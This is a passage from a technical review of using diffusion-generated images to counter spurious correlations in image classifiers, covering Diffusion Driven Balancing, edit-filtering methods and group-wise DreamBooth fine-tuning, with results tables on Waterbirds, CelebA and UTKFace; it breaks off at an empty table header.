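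The test only detects a net change. If editing changed as many predictions from "man" to "woman" as from "woman" to "man", the ratio would stay the same, so counting the changed predictions picture by picture would be more sensitive. The test edits should also come from the generator used for training, because a classifier that had learned one generator's fingerprint could pass a test made with another. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) notes that detectors tend to do poorly on images from generators they haven't seen.

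### Later evidence on fingerprints

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the body-part test on a classifier trained on mixed data. The closest studies show that networks can recognize a generator's fingerprint, which is weaker than showing that a classifier uses it to choose a label.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, made 32,200 synthetic counterparts of ImageNet photographs with four recent generators. They deliberately built a classifier to be right on synthetic images and wrong on real ones. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on the synthetic images and reached 99.25% on the real ones, which is only possible if it can tell the two apart almost every time. Ordinary training didn't produce this behaviour, and networks that did better on synthetic images also tended to do better on real ones. But the experiment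 covers training on synthetic data, where recognizing the source doesn't help a network, whereas in a mixed set it may help a lot.

A small study of breast ultrasound comes closer to the mixed case. Knutson, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Quantum Machine Learning Methods for Cancer Detection using Augmented Datasets*, added 229 synthetic images, all malignant, to the real ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.752, compared with 0.760 for real images alone. A network trained only on synthetic images of all classes reached 0.802, although its accuracy varied widely between runs. These results are consistent with the network learning the shortcut, but the synthetic malignant images also varied very little, and the test set contained only 42 malignant cases.

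Knutson and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of three classes. To look for fingerprints, they passed the same 283 real scans through all three and trained another network to identify which autoencoder had produced each copy. Its median accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Each scan appeared in all three versions, so the network couldn't have relied on the scan's content. They point out that this doesn't prove the cancer classifier used the fingerprints. Their generator also wasn't a diffusion model.

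Mixing real and synthetic images doesn't always do much harm. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) compares classifiers trained on real, synthetic or mixed scans to detect blood clots in the lungs. On one dataset, all three did almost equally well on real test scans. On another, the classifier trained on real scans did best, followed by the mixed one and then the synthetic one. If the mixed classifier had relied heavily on a shortcut, it might have come last. Its training set contained equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which may have given it little opportunity to use one.

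### Giving every group the same edit

The simplest remedy follows from the odds that an edited picture shows a woman:

P(woman | edited) / P(man | edited) = [P(woman) / P(man)] × [P(edited | woman) / P(edited | man)]

In the mixed set, the last factor is about 70/30, or 2.3. If every picture of both men and women has been edited, the factor is 1, and the artifact adds no information. The same has to hold within each kind of scene, so some edits must keep the gender the same, replacing a woman with another woman or a man with another man. Half of the pictures in the synthetic-only set are same-gender edits.

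Adding these neutral edits to the mixed set while keeping the untouched photographs wouldn't be enough. About 77% of the women and 59% of the men would then be edited, so the last factor would still be 1.3, and among the untouched photographs, gender would still depend on the scene.

A neutral edit also has to go through the whole editing process. Models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the picture, so they rebuild the entire photograph even if the mask covers only a nose. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that compressing and rebuilding a picture removes fine detail everywhere and accounts for 97% of the change in the frequency pattern outside the mask. After this step alone, one detector flagged 91% of real photographs as fake. Pasting the original background back removes the traces there but leaves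 the redrawn person.

Some of the trace is just blur. *Déjà VAE* (2026) trains a detector on real photographs passed once through the autoencoder and on photographs blurred by the same amount, which are labeled as real, so the detector can't succeed by treating every blurry picture as fake. Test pictures made in these two ways could show whether a classifier trained on mixed data responds to the generator's fingerprint or only to the loss of detail.

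Even the same process can leave different flaws in different groups. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 1,000 training pictures for each of 40 categories of people. Although the same model made every picture, heatmaps for the "gymnast" class highlighted malformed limbs as typical of a gymnast. An inpainting model could also draw women's faces less clearly than men's, and redrawing a random hand might not expose the difference.

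Another approach is to leave the edits uneven and change the training instead. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) adds a training signal, based on the generating program's record of where the target object is, to discourage the network from relying on backgrounds or artifacts.

### The cost in realism

Equal editing means no real people appear in the training images. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge artifacts in some pictures, such as unclear faces. Training on the synthetic-only set lowered mAP by 0.4 to 0.9 points across three networks on COCO, and by 0.9 to 1.3 on OpenImages, another photo collection. These losses are small, but most of the 51 COCO objects, such as buses and ovens, usually lie outside the mask and are left unedited. Losses would presumably be larger on a task that depends on the person's face or skin.

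Changing a person's gender while preserving everything else is also difficult. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edited the sex of people in test portraits and had five people check each pair, including whether attributes such as hair colour had stayed the same. Only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA passed, and 144 of 632 from another face collection. A training set held to that standard would lose more than two thirds of its edits, and if edits in one direction failed more often than in the other, discarding the failures would unbalance the groups again.

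## Editing the scene around a real object and discarding failed edits: Diffusion Driven Balancing

People can check a few hundred edited portraits by hand, but balancing a training set may take thousands of edits. Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB) automates the check by using the biased classifier to find failed edits. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar first described the method in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (2025), then presented it as *DDB* at the 2025 ICCV computer-vision conference.

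DDB keeps the real scene and repaints the bird as a member of the other class, rather than moving the bird to a new background. To get waterbirds on land, it starts from landbirds on land, the largest group in the Waterbirds dataset, so the forests are real and varied. But the birds, which the classifier has to learn to recognize, are synthetic.

### Turning a landbird into a waterbird

DDB picks its starting images, such as a landbird in a bamboo forest, without group labels. It selects the images in each class on which an ordinary ERM classifier has the lowest loss, because these usually show the background typical of that class. This works well for landbirds, where 1,292 of the 1,300 selected images show land. For waterbirds, the selection covers the whole class, including all 56 birds on land. Repainting one of those 56 birds produces a landbird on land, and the dataset already has many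 of these.

The next step uses textual inversion, with the usual denoising loss, to give Stable Diffusion a new word C for the target class, which goes into the prompt "A photo of a [C] bird". Yazdan Parast and colleagues use 20 to 40 example images per class, preferably from the rare group. They select these images from the validation set using group labels, or from training images with a high loss. Rare-group examples limit the damage from a bad mask. In CelebA, the mask sometimes covers a woman's face as well as her hair, and filling the area using a word learned from women without blond hair then at least produces a woman's face.

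LangSAM, a segmentation model that takes text prompts, finds the bird and outlines it. The result is a mask M that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The inpainting model adds noise only inside the mask:

z_t = (1 − M) ⊙ z₀ + M ⊙ (√ᾱ_t z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε)

Here z₀ is the compressed image, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The method turns the landbird into noise and leaves the bamboo unchanged. The model then denoises the bird's area using the prompt with the learned word for waterbirds. If the edit succeeds, the output shows a waterbird in the same bamboo forest and is labelled "waterbird".

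Images that pass the filter join the real ones, and the ERM classifier continues training on a weighted sum of losses:

L = L_real + γ₁ L_gen1 + γ₂ L_gen2

The last two terms are the average losses on the generated images of each class. For Waterbirds their weights are 6 and 10, so together they have sixteen times the weight of the term for real images. The learning rate is very low, at 0.000005.

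### Two tests for each edit

The first test checks the edited image for the old class, "landbird". Let ψ be the probability of "landbird" that the ERM classifier assigns to the edited image, and Ψ the average probability it assigns to that class over all real landbirds in the training set. DDB discards the edit if ψ ≥ Ψ, since the classifier still rates the image as at least as likely to be a landbird as a typical real one.

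The second test looks for evidence of the new class inside the mask. It uses integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a network's output among the pixels. For pixel k, with x the original image, x′ the edited one and f the classifier's score for "waterbird",

IG_k = (x′_k − x_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x + α(x′ − x))/∂x_k dα

The formula gradually blends the original image into the edited one and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the score along the way. DDB sums IG_k over the mask to get ρ and keeps the edit only if ρ exceeds a threshold P.

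The values IG_k add up to f(x′) − f(x) over the whole image. So if the edit changes nothing outside the mask, ρ is the rise in the waterbird score. This score must be the network's raw output (a logit), because some of the published thresholds are 2 and a probability can't rise by more than 1. For Waterbirds, P is 1 for both classes.

The tests overlap, but each can catch failures that the other misses. Suppose the average Ψ is 97% and the classifier gives the original photograph a 99% probability of being a landbird.

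- LangSAM misses the bird, so the picture hardly changes and the probability stays at 99%. The edit fails the first test.
- The model paints a shapeless blob. The landbird score drops and the probability falls to 70%, but the waterbird score doesn't rise. The edit passes the first test and fails the second.
- The model paints a convincing gull. The probability of "landbird" falls to 80% and the waterbird score rises by 1.5. DDB keeps the image, even though the classifier still labels it a landbird.

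### When a biased classifier is a useful filter

The third example shows why the filter can work even with a biased classifier. The classifier relies on the background, but the edit leaves the background unchanged, so a change in the classifier's output should come from the repainted area. DDB only needs the classifier to be less confident than usual in "landbird", even if it still misclassifies a waterbird in a forest. ERM networks can detect such a change because they learn to recognize birds as well as backgrounds, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed with birds on grey backgrounds.

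The reasoning fails if the mask extends beyond the bird. Stable Diffusion may then paint water around the bird's legs, which raises the classifier's waterbird score. The second test counts every pixel in the mask, so it can't distinguish an increase caused by the water from one caused by the bird. If the bird still looks like a landbird, the training set gains a landbird on water labeled "waterbird", which teaches the classifier the original shortcut.

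The opposite error is also possible. A generated bird may closely resemble a species that the classifier recognizes only at sea. The image's waterbird score then barely rises, and DDB discards it even though the classifier could have learned a lot from it.

### Results with and without pruning

The table gives worst-group accuracy from *DDB*, which takes the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. DaC (Decompose-and-Compose) combines parts of real images from different classes and needs no generator. The MetaShift results are for the smaller version of that dataset.

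| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| DaC | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| DDB without pruning | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| DDB | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

On Waterbirds, DDB performs about as well as last-layer retraining, which generates no images. On CelebA it does worse, and its average accuracy is 87.3%, compared with 91.3% for last-layer retraining and 96.0% for ERM. It leads clearly only on MetaShift. DDB needs no group labels for the training images, but its users choose settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so Luo and colleagues list it among the methods that use group information.

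Pruning added 1.7 points on Waterbirds, 4.1 on CelebA and 0.6 on MetaShift. It removed 924 of 2,412 edits on Waterbirds. On CelebA it removed 43% of the edits that started from blond people and apparently 62% of those that started from people without blond hair. (One table lists 120,000 edits of people without blond hair, but another lists 12,000, which fits the size of the training set.) Many of the CelebA edits failed because the person was bald or wore a hat, so LangSAM couldn't find any hair.

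On MetaShift, the filter rejected 75% of the edits meant to turn dogs into cats, but only 34% of those meant to turn cats into dogs. Many of the dogs were tiny or missing from the picture, and LangSAM sometimes selected another animal. More than half of all the edits were discarded, but this changed worst-group accuracy by the equivalent of only one or two images in a test set of 201 cats and 259 dogs.

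None of these comparisons shows that the filter discards the right images, because pruning also reduces the number of generated images, which itself affects accuracy. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.6% to 87.1% depending on how many images Yazdan Parast and colleagues added to each rare group. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a control that would help here, a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects each generated image by chance.

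The number of example images for textual inversion had a larger effect on Waterbirds than pruning did.

| Example images | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits discarded | 1,018 | 818 | 804 | 737 | 782 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 88.9% | 90.5% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% |

The setting with the fewest discarded edits gave the best classifier, which suggests that the filter responds to image quality. (The 737 edits discarded at this setting differs from the 924 reported in the pruning experiment.) But the headline score of 93.0% appears only at 30 examples, and neighbouring settings score about three points lower. The published spread of 0.1 points comes from repeating the final training stage without generating new images. A typical result for DDB on Waterbirds may therefore be closer to 90%, below last-layer retraining.

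DDB's training set also allows the real-versus-synthetic shortcut, since nearly all generated images with land backgrounds show waterbirds, and most of those with water backgrounds show landbirds. Yazdan Parast and colleagues don't test for the shortcut directly, but the classifier's accuracy on real test images shows that it didn't rely mainly on this shortcut. The classifier started from a network that already had useful bird features, and training changed them slowly, which may have helped.

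### How an edit fails

DDB is meant to change the class and keep the scene the same. Most other editing methods do the reverse. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation). A captioning model describes the training images, and GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "standing on the beach looking up". Stable Diffusion then edits each photograph to match a setting.

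A background edit that accidentally turns a gull into a sparrow makes the image's label false. If the edit fails to change the background, the label is still correct, but the image adds to the imbalance it was meant to reduce. The equivalent failure in DDB, leaving the bird unchanged, is worse because the image still gets the new label.

An edit can also change other attributes along with the intended one. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) gives an example from CelebA, in which an editing method called ACE made young women look older and put dark patches on some of their chins. Beards correlate with age among the men in the dataset, and the edit applied this correlation to women. A classifier trained on such images could stop relying on one spurious attribute and start relying on another. Formal axioms for causal counterfactuals address this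 problem, which matters most when one attribute causes another.

The direction of an edit affects how often it fails. *SafetyPairs* (2025) makes pairs of images that differ only in whether they violate a safety policy. Its edits were more realistic when they turned unsafe images into safe ones than the reverse, because most unsafe images have a single offending feature to remove. The direction is less flexible in DDB, since each rare group needs its own edits.

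### What the usual measures detect

CLIP similarity to a text such as "a photo of a bird" reveals total failures, where the bird has vanished or the picture has become an abstract pattern. With a suitable prompt, it can also show whether the new background is there. It is much worse at distinguishing similar classes. Michaeli and Fried (2024), in *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation*, generated pictures of car parts and kept only those that CLIP matched to the right car model. This filter gave worse accuracy than no filter, probably because CLIP can't tell one car's tail lights from another's.

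A classifier trained for the task can make those distinctions, but its predictions are only useful if it hasn't learned the same spurious correlation. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses an "oracle" classifier. In the main dataset of tissue samples, tumours are correlated with the hospital that supplied the image. The oracle trains on a larger dataset without that correlation and predicts both the tissue type and the hospital. It can detect an edit that changes the class, leaves the intended attribute alone or changes both. It won't detect changes to anything it wasn't trained to predict, such as stain colour.

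LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the features of a pretrained network. It is zero if the edit did nothing, and high whether the edit replaced the background or ruined the bird. Computing it separately for the bird and the background would be more informative. For ALIA, the difference should be small on the bird and large around it, and for DDB the other way round. For portraits, the distance between two faces in a face-recognition network can be used in a similar way. It can show that an edit has turned the sitter into someone else, but not whether the hair has changed colour.

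The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares whole collections of images. It summarizes the features of each collection by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated images. FID doesn't compare each edited image with its original or use labels, so swapping all the "landbird" and "waterbird" labels wouldn't change it. Copies of the real images would get a perfect score of zero.

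Michaeli and Fried show how misleading this can be by comparing three methods on photographs of aircraft. Real Guidance makes slight changes to real images, ALIA makes larger ones, and their own method, SaSPA, generates new images from the outlines of real aircraft. They also tested the methods on a biased dataset of two similar aircraft models, in which Airbus planes never appear on grass and Boeing planes never appear on roads. The last column gives accuracy on those missing combinations, with a simplified version of SaSPA.

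| Method | FID | LPIPS | Accuracy, full dataset | Accuracy, missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Guidance | 3.39 | 0.11 | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| ALIA | 4.59 | 0.24 | 83.1% | 25.1% |
| SaSPA | 7.89 | 0.55 | 86.6% | 41.5% |

The method with the worst FID produced the best classifiers, and accuracy on the missing combinations rose with LPIPS. Accuracy on those combinations was 10.2% with ordinary augmentation alone and 41.5% with SaSPA, but even 41.5% is worse than guessing between two models. Accuracy on the usual combinations fell from 88.2% with ordinary augmentation to 81.9% with SaSPA. A high LPIPS also does not mean that the labels are correct, so Michaeli and Fried recommend looking at the images as well.

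Human checks can find all of these failures except artifacts too faint to see and distinctions that need an expert. Their main drawback is cost, so some projects use people only for the doubtful cases. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), classifiers labeled each original and edited image, and people inspected the pairs whose labels did not match the intended change. The classifiers were less accurate on synthetic images, so some of the flagged edits were presumably fine. More seriously, people may never see a failed edit if the classifiers wrongly label it as correct. *SafetyPairs* checks each edit with a model that answers questions about images, then has people validate the edits that pass.

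### Filters that share the bias

ALIA's own filter has two parts. The first uses CLIP to discard a picture if texts such as "a photo of a scene" fit it better than "a photo of a bird". The second uses a classifier trained on the original data. For each class, Dunlap and colleagues set a threshold equal to the classifier's average probability for the correct label on training images. They discard an edit if the classifier predicts any class with a probability at or above that class's threshold. They consider the edit too similar to the original to be useful if the prediction matches the label, and otherwise assume that the edit has changed the class.

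The second assumption is unsafe when the classifier is biased. Dunlap and colleagues tested ALIA on a version of Waterbirds in which all 874 landbirds in the training set are on land and all 265 waterbirds are on water. If ALIA changes a landbird's background from forest to lake and leaves the bird intact, it produces the kind of image the training set lacks. But a classifier that relies on the background will confidently predict "waterbird", and the filter will discard the edit as a corrupted landbird. A more realistic lake makes this error more likely. DDB avoids this particular error by keeping the background fixed.

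Filtering raised ALIA's class-averaged accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.2% to 71.4%, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. On CUB, the collection of photographs that supplies the birds in Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.7%. The CUB task is to identify species, with no bias deliberately introduced, so a confident wrong prediction there is better evidence of a failed edit. ALIA's wider results need some caution. In a notice published with their code, Dunlap and colleagues report that a bug made them rerun their experiments, and that ordinary augmentation then did better than ALIA on CUB.

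*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) criticizes ALIA for being "open-loop", meaning it never revises its prompts based on the images they produce or the classifier's mistakes. Such feedback can direct generation towards what the classifier gets wrong, but it doesn't show whether an image's label is correct.

Replacing the classifier with CLIP may introduce a different bias that CLIP shares with the generator. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text model, and both models learned from captioned web photographs, in which waterbirds are mostly near water. If the generator adds a pond to a forest, the pond may lead CLIP to rate the picture as a better match for "waterbird".

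An oracle would avoid both problems, but anyone with enough unbiased data to train one could use that data to train the final classifier instead. A mask is easier to obtain. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies* tests a filter that gives each pixel a weight of +1 if it belongs to the feature that defines the class and −1 if not. The filter multiplies each weight by the size of the change at that pixel and adds up the results. The sign of the sum shows whether most of the change is in the right part of the image. This doesn't require a classifier, but it also doesn't measure whether the bird was repainted well.

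For Waterbirds, another option would be to cut out the edited bird, place it on a plain grey background and classify the resulting image. Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM network did well on such images, so even a biased classifier might be a fairly reliable check on the bird once the background is gone. The check would still depend on an accurate mask.

### The cost of strict filtering

A filter can also be too strict. Suppose an editor makes 1,000 images that should show waterbirds on land, but 200 of them still show landbirds. A biased classifier recognizes 60% of waterbirds on land and mistakes 1% of landbirds on land for waterbirds. Keeping only the images it labels "waterbird" leaves 480 good edits and 2 bad ones, so the share of false labels falls from 20% to 0.4%. But this also discards the 320 good edits that the classifier gets wrong, which are the most useful for training it.

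Michaeli and Fried measured this effect with car parts, using half of the training data. Their filter keeps a generated image if the true class is among the original classifier's top k predictions.

| Filter | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.4% |
| CLIP, matching the exact class | 48.1% |
| ALIA's confidence filter | 49.6% |
| True class ranked first | 47.4% |
| True class in the top 5 | 49.6% |
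| True class in the top 10 | 49.8% |
| True class in the top 20 | 49.4% |
| Top 10, plus ALIA's CLIP filter | 50.1% |

Requiring a correct prediction did two points worse than using no filter. The best combination gained only 0.7 points, partly because few of SaSPA's pictures needed removing (4.5% on the full car-parts dataset). This kind of leniency doesn't work with two classes, because the true class is always in the top two. DDB's rule is one lenient option in that case, since it requires only a shift in the prediction.

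A classifier trained on fewer real images is a less reliable filter. Michaeli and Fried turned off their filter when they had only four or eight training images per class. A rare group can be just as small, even when its class has thousands of images.

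## Fine-tuning the generator on a biased dataset: DreamBooth models for each group

Filtering out bad images can't supply good ones that the generator rarely makes. In a comparison presented at AAAI 2026, Basu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a "photo of a waterbird on land", with "water" as a negative prompt, which names something to keep out of the image. More than half of the samples they publish still contain water.

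Such pictures belong to the common group, so they add to the imbalance. Basu and colleagues tried to avoid this by fine-tuning the generator on the dataset itself, one group at a time.

### How a generator picks up correlations

A diffusion model's noise prediction has the smallest squared error when it is an average over the training data:

ε_θ(z_t, t, c) = average of ε, given z_t and c

When generation starts, z_t is almost pure noise, so the caption c is nearly the only information available. If nine in ten training photographs captioned "duck" show a pond, the first steps will usually move the image towards a pond. *Balancing Act* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion put a duck on water and a crow on land when the prompt named no background.

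Naming an unusual background in the prompt may not override the model's default, because few training captions describe such scenes. *RADIANCE* (2026) uses the term "compositional rarity" for cases where a model may have learned each part well but had very few training examples that combine them. The object's usual appearance then tends to suppress the unusual attribute. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) also finds that diffusion models often fail on prompts that conflict with correlations in their training data.

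Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely a generator follows its training data. They automatically labelled the perceived gender of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. For words such as "sailor", they took the matching images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share of women. They then generated 100 images per word with Stable Diffusion and calculated the share again. A linear fit to the dataset's shares explained 64% of the variance in the generated shares for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for 1.4, which Basu and colleagues used.

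Those models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that Girrbach and colleagues expect to be similar to the smaller one. They suggest that indirect associations and the training process may explain some of the remaining variance. The study covers gender, not backgrounds, but a generator could learn to associate ducks with ponds in the same way.

Guidance, a standard way of making pictures match their captions, can strengthen these associations:

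ε̂ = ω ε_θ(z_t, t, c) + (1 − ω) ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)

Here ∅ is an empty caption. The formula multiplies the difference the caption makes by ω, which Basu and colleagues set to 7.5. A negative prompt replaces the empty caption, so the image moves away from what the prompt describes. But the caption "waterbird on land" also brings in things the model associates with "waterbird", such as a pond, and guidance can amplify these along with the bird.

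Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, add a term that isolates the unusual part of the prompt:

s × [ε_θ(z_t, t, rare) − ε_θ(z_t, t, common)]

Jiang and colleagues give the example of "a hairy octopus" as the rare prompt and "an octopus" as the common one. With "a waterbird on land" and "a waterbird", the prompts' shared associations would largely cancel, leaving mostly the effect of "on land". The method needs no extra training, and they report better results than earlier methods on RareBench, a set of unusual prompts.

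### Newer generators and unusual combinations

Generators have become much better at following ordinary prompts. Overall scores on *UniGenBench++* (2025) range from 62.0 for Stable-Image-Ultra to 92.7 for Nano Banana Pro, with FLUX-2-Pro at 88.4. On *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), which tests composition and reasoning, FLUX.1-dev scores 42.2, Qwen-Image 58.9 and Nano Banana Pro 85.0. Neither overall score measures rare combinations separately, and Jiang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3.0 still struggles with them.

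*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie et al., 2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to build a test set that includes pairs of objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs. A segmentation model found 89.5% of the requested object categories in the first image and 95.9% within three attempts. After further checks and cutting the typical and atypical sets to equal size, 44.6% of the scenes remained. These figures combine typical and atypical scenes, so they don't show how much harder the atypical ones were to generate. They also don't measure the failure in Waterbirds, where the image contains the bird but also unwanted water, which isn't one of COCO's 80 object categories.

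Better prompt following doesn't guarantee better training images either. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* compares classifiers trained on pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, generated from the class names alone. Accuracy on real photographs was 45.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 28.2% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 9.9% with Qwen-Image, while training on real photographs gave 73.0%. The newer models' pictures often have a centred object and a plain or blurred background. Detailed captions helped considerably, but they came from the real photographs. A newer generator might therefore put the gull in the forest more reliably while producing images less like those in the dataset.

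### Four ways to make the pictures

Basu and colleagues compared four generators, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first is the unmodified model, prompted with the class and the spurious attribute. The other three learn from the training images of each group.

The second uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

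W′ = W + BA

If W is 1,280 × 1,280, then B is 1,280 × r and A is r × 1,280. Basu and colleagues set r to 16, so training adjusts 40,960 numbers instead of 1.6 million. They trained one such model per group for 200 steps. Each model saw only as many images as the smallest group has, which is 56 for Waterbirds. The captions used ordinary words, such as "Photo of a waterbird on land".

The third generator uses DreamBooth, a method designed to reproduce a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five pictures. The captions refer to the subject by a special token, [V]. Basu and colleagues instead used the token for a whole group, sampling 100 images from each group. For Waterbirds, the caption was "photo of a [V] bird", which names neither the class nor the background, so the token and the tuned weights together had to represent both.

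One token may not cover such varied images, since blond men share little except hair colour and gender. The fourth method, Clustered DreamBooth, divides each group into clusters of images with similar CLIP features and fits a model to each cluster. The number of clusters per group is about one twentieth of the smallest group's size, capped at 20. Waterbirds gets three per group, UTKFace five and CelebA 20, so CelebA needs 80 models. Each cluster supplies the same number of pictures so that the largest does not dominate.

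LoRA and DreamBooth can be combined, since LoRA determines which weights change and DreamBooth determines how captions refer to the examples. Basu and colleagues also used LoRA to train their DreamBooth models, so the methods they compared differ mainly in captions, example images and clustering.

### Selecting images and training the classifier

Each method generated 5,000 images per group. Basu and colleagues ranked them by a combined CLIP score and kept the best 75%, or 3,750 per group:

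score = α × (similarity to "Photo of a {class}") + (1 − α) × (similarity to the group's average real image)

α is set to 0.5. The first term specifies the class but not the background, so it can't be relied on to filter out a waterbird on water when the intended background is land, and might even score that image higher. The second term is more useful because it averages over real images from the intended group.

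With Clustered DreamBooth, this selection gave about three points higher worst-group accuracy on each dataset than choosing images at random. But on Waterbirds, keeping all the images gave the same 88.1% as keeping the best 75%, while a random selection gave 84.9%. Using far fewer generated images barely changed the results, so discarding images at random shouldn't do that much harm. Some of the apparent benefit of filtering may therefore be due to chance.

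A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet is then trained on the balanced synthetic images. Like the two-stage method of From Fake to Real, this approach uses synthetic and real images in separate stages, but its second stage freezes the features and fits only the last layer to the real training set. Both stages give equal weight to the ordinary classification loss and a supervised contrastive loss, which brings the features of same-class images closer together and separates those of different classes.

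Fitting the last layer to biased photographs could restore the bias, but only if the frozen features still encode the background in a form the layer can use. Basu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 87.4% on Waterbirds when they balanced the real data for this stage and 87.8% when they didn't, so the last layer seems to have relearned little of the tendency to rely on the background. On CelebA, updating the whole network on balanced real data raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 88.8%.

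Mixing real and synthetic images in one stage worked much less well. When Basu and colleagues combined real and Clustered DreamBooth images so that every group had the same size, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 46.7%, slightly below the 47.8% for ERM and far below the 84.1% for the two-stage version. They attribute the drop to differences between the real and synthetic images. A classifier that used those differences as a shortcut would have the same effect, so making the synthetic images resemble the dataset evidently didn't make them safe to mix with real ones.

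### Results on the original datasets

The UTKFace task is to classify gender, with age as the spurious attribute. In the training set, most females are adults (5,730 women and 636 girls), while most males are children (934 boys and 103 men). The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by the average of the group accuracies. SELF, by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, is a form of last-layer retraining that needs fewer group labels.

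| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 / 88.0% | 47.8 / 94.9% | 74.3 / 84.5% |
| From Fake to Real | 69.5 / 84.0% | 68.9 / 85.7% | 67.4 / 81.4% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 74.6 / 80.5% | 76.4 / 84.2% | 62.0 / 83.3% |
| LoRA | 86.5 / 89.9% | 82.3 / 87.2% | 68.6 / 85.6% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 / 90.1% | 82.1 / 87.9% | 57.9 / 80.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 / 90.2% | 84.1 / 88.4% | 76.0 / 83.5% |
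| Group DRO | 91.4 / 93.5% | 88.9 / 92.9% | 81.6 / 85.9% |
| SELF | 93.0 / 94.0% | 83.9 / 91.1% | 65.9 / 82.3% |

Fine-tuning the generator made the largest difference on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 14.7 points higher with DreamBooth than with plain Stable Diffusion. Correct backgrounds, a closer match to the dataset, or both could explain this. Waterbirds images look unnatural because the birds are pasted in, and a generator that hasn't been fine-tuned wouldn't be expected to reproduce that look. Basu and colleagues don't measure the two effects separately.

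Even so, Group DRO on the real images alone did better than every generative method on all three datasets. Clustered DreamBooth was 3.3 points behind Group DRO on Waterbirds, 4.8 on CelebA and 5.6 on UTKFace. Clustered DreamBooth led SELF by only 0.2 points on CelebA, but by 10.1 on UTKFace. None of the generative methods is worth the extra effort when there are enough rare images and labels for Group DRO.

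Clustering helped with faces but not with birds. On UTKFace, DreamBooth without clusters scored 16.4 points below ERM, and its pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and demographic groups. With five clusters per group, the pictures were more varied and accuracy rose by 18.1 points. Clustered DreamBooth was the only generative method to beat ERM on this dataset, by 1.7 points, with a spread of 1.2 points across three runs.

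The classifiers got most of their worst-group accuracy from the synthetic images. After the first stage, before any training on the target dataset's real images, the Clustered DreamBooth classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 87.4% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. The second stage raised each by less than a point. With plain Stable Diffusion, the second stage raised worst-group accuracy by 9.2 points on Waterbirds but lowered it by 1.9 points on CelebA.

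### When 99.9% of the images follow the bias

Basu and colleagues then removed nearly all the rare-group images, so that 99.9% of the training images came from the common groups. At that ratio, a version of Waterbirds with all 4,555 common images would have only about five rare ones, too few to fit a generator to.

Basu and colleagues therefore generated images of each rare group with models fitted to a common group. For blond men, they used the models fitted to blond women and changed the gender in the prompt. For waterbirds on land, they used the models fitted to waterbirds on water, stressed "land" in the prompt, and added "water" as a negative prompt. With the DreamBooth models, they also dropped the learned token [V] because they noticed that the images then matched the requested group better.

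This makes sense if the token now means something close to "blond woman". Without the token, "male" and "blond hair" can keep the meanings they had before fine-tuning, while the tuned weights still make the image look like CelebA. The filter used only the class-name term, because the rare groups had too few real images for a reliable average. The table again shows worst-group accuracy and the average over groups.

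| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
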